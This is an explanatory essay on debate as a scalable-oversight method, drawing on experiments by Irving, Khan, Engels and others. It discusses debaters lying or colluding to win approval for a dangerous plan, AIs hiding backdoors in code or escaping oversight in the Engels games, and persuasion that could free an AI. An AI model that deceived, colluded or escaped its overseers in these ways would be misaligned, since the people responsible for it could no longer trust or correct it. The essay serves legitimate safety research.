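Suppose Alice says in statement 4 that a drug trial had 40 patients, then makes an argument in statement 60 that assumes it had 400. The judge has forgotten statement 4, but Bob can quote it next to statement 60, and software can confirm the quotation. The judge can then see the two contradictory statements together. It would be harder for Bob to show that Alice has avoided ten questions in a row, because the evidence is spread over the whole debate. He could summarise it, but Alice could dispute the summary.

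Real judges lose track well before 100 statements. Khan and colleagues ran debates of only three rounds, but in a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. The same was true of 11% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. Hearing two sides gives the judge more to keep track of. Some judges also stop too soon. In Michael's debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who ended the debate after one round.

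Several short debates about separate parts of a long report or an agent's log would probably work better than one long debate. The debaters would still need permission to connect the parts.

### Equal debaters

If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't refute, leaving the judge with an unanswered argument. Training a model against a copy of itself solves the simplest form of this problem, because both sides have the same abilities. It also gives each side an opponent that improves at the same pace.

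Two copies of the same model can still be unequally matched in a particular debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that a model may argue some positions better than others, regardless of which are true. Obfuscated arguments can create a similar imbalance, because a model may be able to argue for a false claim but not find the flaw in that argument.

Debaters can also become unequal during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can make each debater practise against older versions of its opponent, including versions that lied, though this doesn't always prevent such cycles.

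The scoring can encourage lies too. Suppose Bob is losing, and an honest reply would win 20% of the time while a wild accusation would win 25%. If only winning counts, he should make the accusation. Irving and colleagues suggest scores from −1 to 1, with one side's gain still equal to the other's loss. If the honest reply earns −0.2 on average, and the accusation earns 0.4 when it works and −1 when it fails, the accusation averages −0.65, so Bob does better with the honest reply. The judge then has to decide how badly the loser lost, which is harder than naming a winner.

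Another variant uses a new pair of debaters at every step. The debater arguing Alice's side at step seven then has no reason to defend a false statement from step two. But the judge has to decide who did better at each step, which is like asking a novice to identify the mistakes in a game of Go.

### Why neither debater may gain by colluding

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would probably make things worse. Developers have no independent test of honesty, so they would be rewarding the debaters for seeming honest, and both could earn the full reward by telling the same plausible lie.

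In a zero-sum game, Bob loses whenever Alice's lie succeeds, so he has a reason to expose it. Formats that let both sides win lack this incentive. Elasky and colleagues used one such format, which was harmless because they knew the answers and weren't training any models. In training without known answers, models would have to be rewarded based on the judge's opinion instead of correctness, and both could gain by endorsing any wrong solution the judge would accept.

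Zero-sum rewards remove one motive for collusion, but two models may still cooperate if both care about something other than the reward, such as getting a dangerous plan approved. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists collusion between advanced debaters as a possibility its experiments don't cover. The risk is greatest when debate is used to supervise AI agents and automated researchers, because both debaters may be copies of the system under suspicion.

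### Speaking first or second

The second speaker can respond to what the first has just said, and the last speaker can't be answered. This helped the second player in the digit game and most of the models in Carro's debates on moral questions. Irving and colleagues expected that such an advantage would be measurable, and proposed three ways to remove it:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
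| Simultaneous statements | Both debaters write each statement without seeing the other's latest one | Training may be noisier or harder |
| Two debates | The debaters swap places, and the judge compares their overall performance | The judge has twice as much to read |
| Extra points | One side gets a fixed bonus, as the second player does in Go (6.5 points) | The judge has to give scores, not just pick a winner |

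*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found no significant difference between debaters taking turns and writing simultaneously, or between shorter and longer debates. But its questions were primary-school mathematics problems, so there may have been too little to argue about for the order to matter.

### Letting debaters read each other's thoughts

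Debaters, like chess players, normally can't see each other's plans. Irving and colleagues suggested removing this privacy by giving each debater the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) from earlier steps. The two debaters would then resemble a single system arguing both sides.

If Bob could see Alice's activations, he could easily discover when she knew that a statement was false. The developers would have to treat the shared activations as fixed during training, so that Alice didn't learn to think in ways that manipulate Bob.

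Irving and colleagues point out that a debater can discover a lie without being able to refute it. Bob may know that Alice is lying but have nothing to show the judge, who can't read activations. The method also wouldn't help if Alice sincerely believed a false claim, or if neither debater knew where an argument went wrong. It makes deliberate deception harder, which matters most when the debaters might be scheming.

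### How far ahead can the debaters be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues had models of many strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

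The overseer has a 50% chance if the scores are equal, 24% if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 behind.

A model's skill at a particular game rises with its general ability only within a range. Below that range it can't play at all, and above it it can't improve, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how each side's skill rose with its general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

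They then considered oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. The last column shows the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happens as models become more capable | Success |
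|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the one secret killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

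Debate did best by far, and it is encouraging that stronger debaters weren't much better at defeating a given judge. But 51.7% is a poor result in absolute terms, since a judge who guessed at random between two answers would be right half the time. This baseline also makes debate look better than it should in comparison with the other games.

Oversight in stages may not make debate work either. If the debaters' strength doesn't affect how hard they are to oversee, the first stage, which has the weakest judge, is as hard as having that judge oversee the strongest debaters directly, and each further stage adds another chance to fail.

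These estimates come from short games. Even if a judge picks the right answer to a trick question, the debater may not be safe to use as the next overseer.

Other experiments suggest that the gap in ability between judge and debaters can be too small as well as too large. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 experiments by Kenton's group, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker. Their own results with AI judges looked similar, and they tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. But the human judges in their study, who presumably had the largest gap, did benefit from debate, so a single measure of ability probably can't predict which judges debate will help.

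### Does the method reward honesty?

Most experiments measure how often the judge is right. Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a method meant to make models honest, because a judge who believes whatever a model says can still score well. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be right just as often, but would not penalize the model if it started lying.

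They propose the agent score difference, which compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

Agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the model argues for that instead)

If the judge gives the truthful model a probability of 0.8 and the lying model 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a model does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities needn't add to 1, because they come from separate conversations. The credulous judge gives both models a probability of 1, so the difference is 0.

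Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models arguing had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other method they tried. Hearing a single argument was no better than letting the judge answer alone, and consultancy was worse than both. They think consultancy did worse because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Debates between more persuasive models also rewarded honesty more, which agrees with Khan's result.

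For simultaneous debates between identical models, the new measure is equivalent to judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is called honest. The earlier accuracy figures for such debates therefore remain valid, but the comparison with consultancy changes. Accuracy is still the better measure for someone who only wants the right answer today, while the difference in reward matters more for training.

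Like nearly all debate experiments, the benchmark is limited because its dishonest debaters are models that researchers instructed to lie. A model that had learned to deceive might do it more skilfully.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

Nobody can yet test debate on systems more capable than any person. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving argued about how hard it is to align such systems and discussed scalable oversight in depth, according to gustaf's transcript. Yudkowsky's doubts about current human institutions apply to any approach.

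An older argument of Yudkowsky's is a more direct threat to debate. Irving and colleagues (2018) cite him for the concern that a sufficiently strong AI could use text alone to persuade a person to do something dangerous. Judges are exposed to this attack because they have to read what the debaters write.

Irving and colleagues replied that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge. If debaters may write only short statements, Alice needs many of them, and Bob can win by warning the judge after the first few. Developers might also notice early attempts, for example if the first speaker starts to win every time. This is a good answer to clumsy manipulation, but Irving and colleagues concede that the first successful attack might free the AI before anyone could correct it.

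Irving's strongest argument for hope is that researchers can look for failures before superintelligent systems exist. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he proposes studying superintelligence through mathematical models and small experiments designed to reveal a particular obstacle. The debates between people that revealed obfuscated arguments are a good example of such experiments.

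However, Irving told 80,000 Hours that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", debate included, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified setting. Current models also lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours, so today's experiments don't show what much stronger debaters would do.

The current evidence therefore fits Yudkowsky's pessimism at least as well as Irving's hope. Finding the problem of obfuscated arguments early was useful, but six years later Irving says there is still no good solution. His hope depends on research progressing faster than it has so far, and on people having time to use it.

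### The most demanding assumption for each use

When a person consults a single debate, the models have probably never practised on that person, but debaters in training get thousands of attempts against the same judge, so even a rare blind spot matters. An AI that acts as an agent or does research may also have something to gain from deceiving its overseers, which is why the safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs several demanding assumptions to hold at once.

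| Use | Hardest requirement for the judge | Hardest requirement for the debaters | What happens if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long documents | Notice the decisive quotation | Find the passage that the other side leaves out | A genuine quotation misleads the judge |
| Checking mathematics and programs | Test the critic's claims instead of trusting them | The critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions | The judge repeats the critic's mistakes |
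| Supplying rewards for training | Have no predictable errors that a debater can reach | The critic must keep up with the solver, with no gain from colluding | Rewards rise while answers get worse |
| Assessing disputed facts | Give up a confident but wrong belief | Know the current evidence and argue both sides equally well | The familiar or better-argued claim wins |
| Making moral and personal decisions | Reach a verdict that they would still endorse after more thought | Raise considerations that the judge would rather ignore | The verdict repeats the judge's prejudice |
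| Making professional decisions | Weigh several considerations fairly for the people affected | Know the whole case and have equal skill | The side with the better advocate wins |
| Supervising agents | Recognise harm that is spread over many steps | Foresee consequences and show how the steps connect | A harmful action goes ahead |
| Supervising AI safety research | Judge unfamiliar questions and combine many related studies without systematic error | Hold back no good arguments in training, and expose flaws in very long ones | A dangerous system looks safe |
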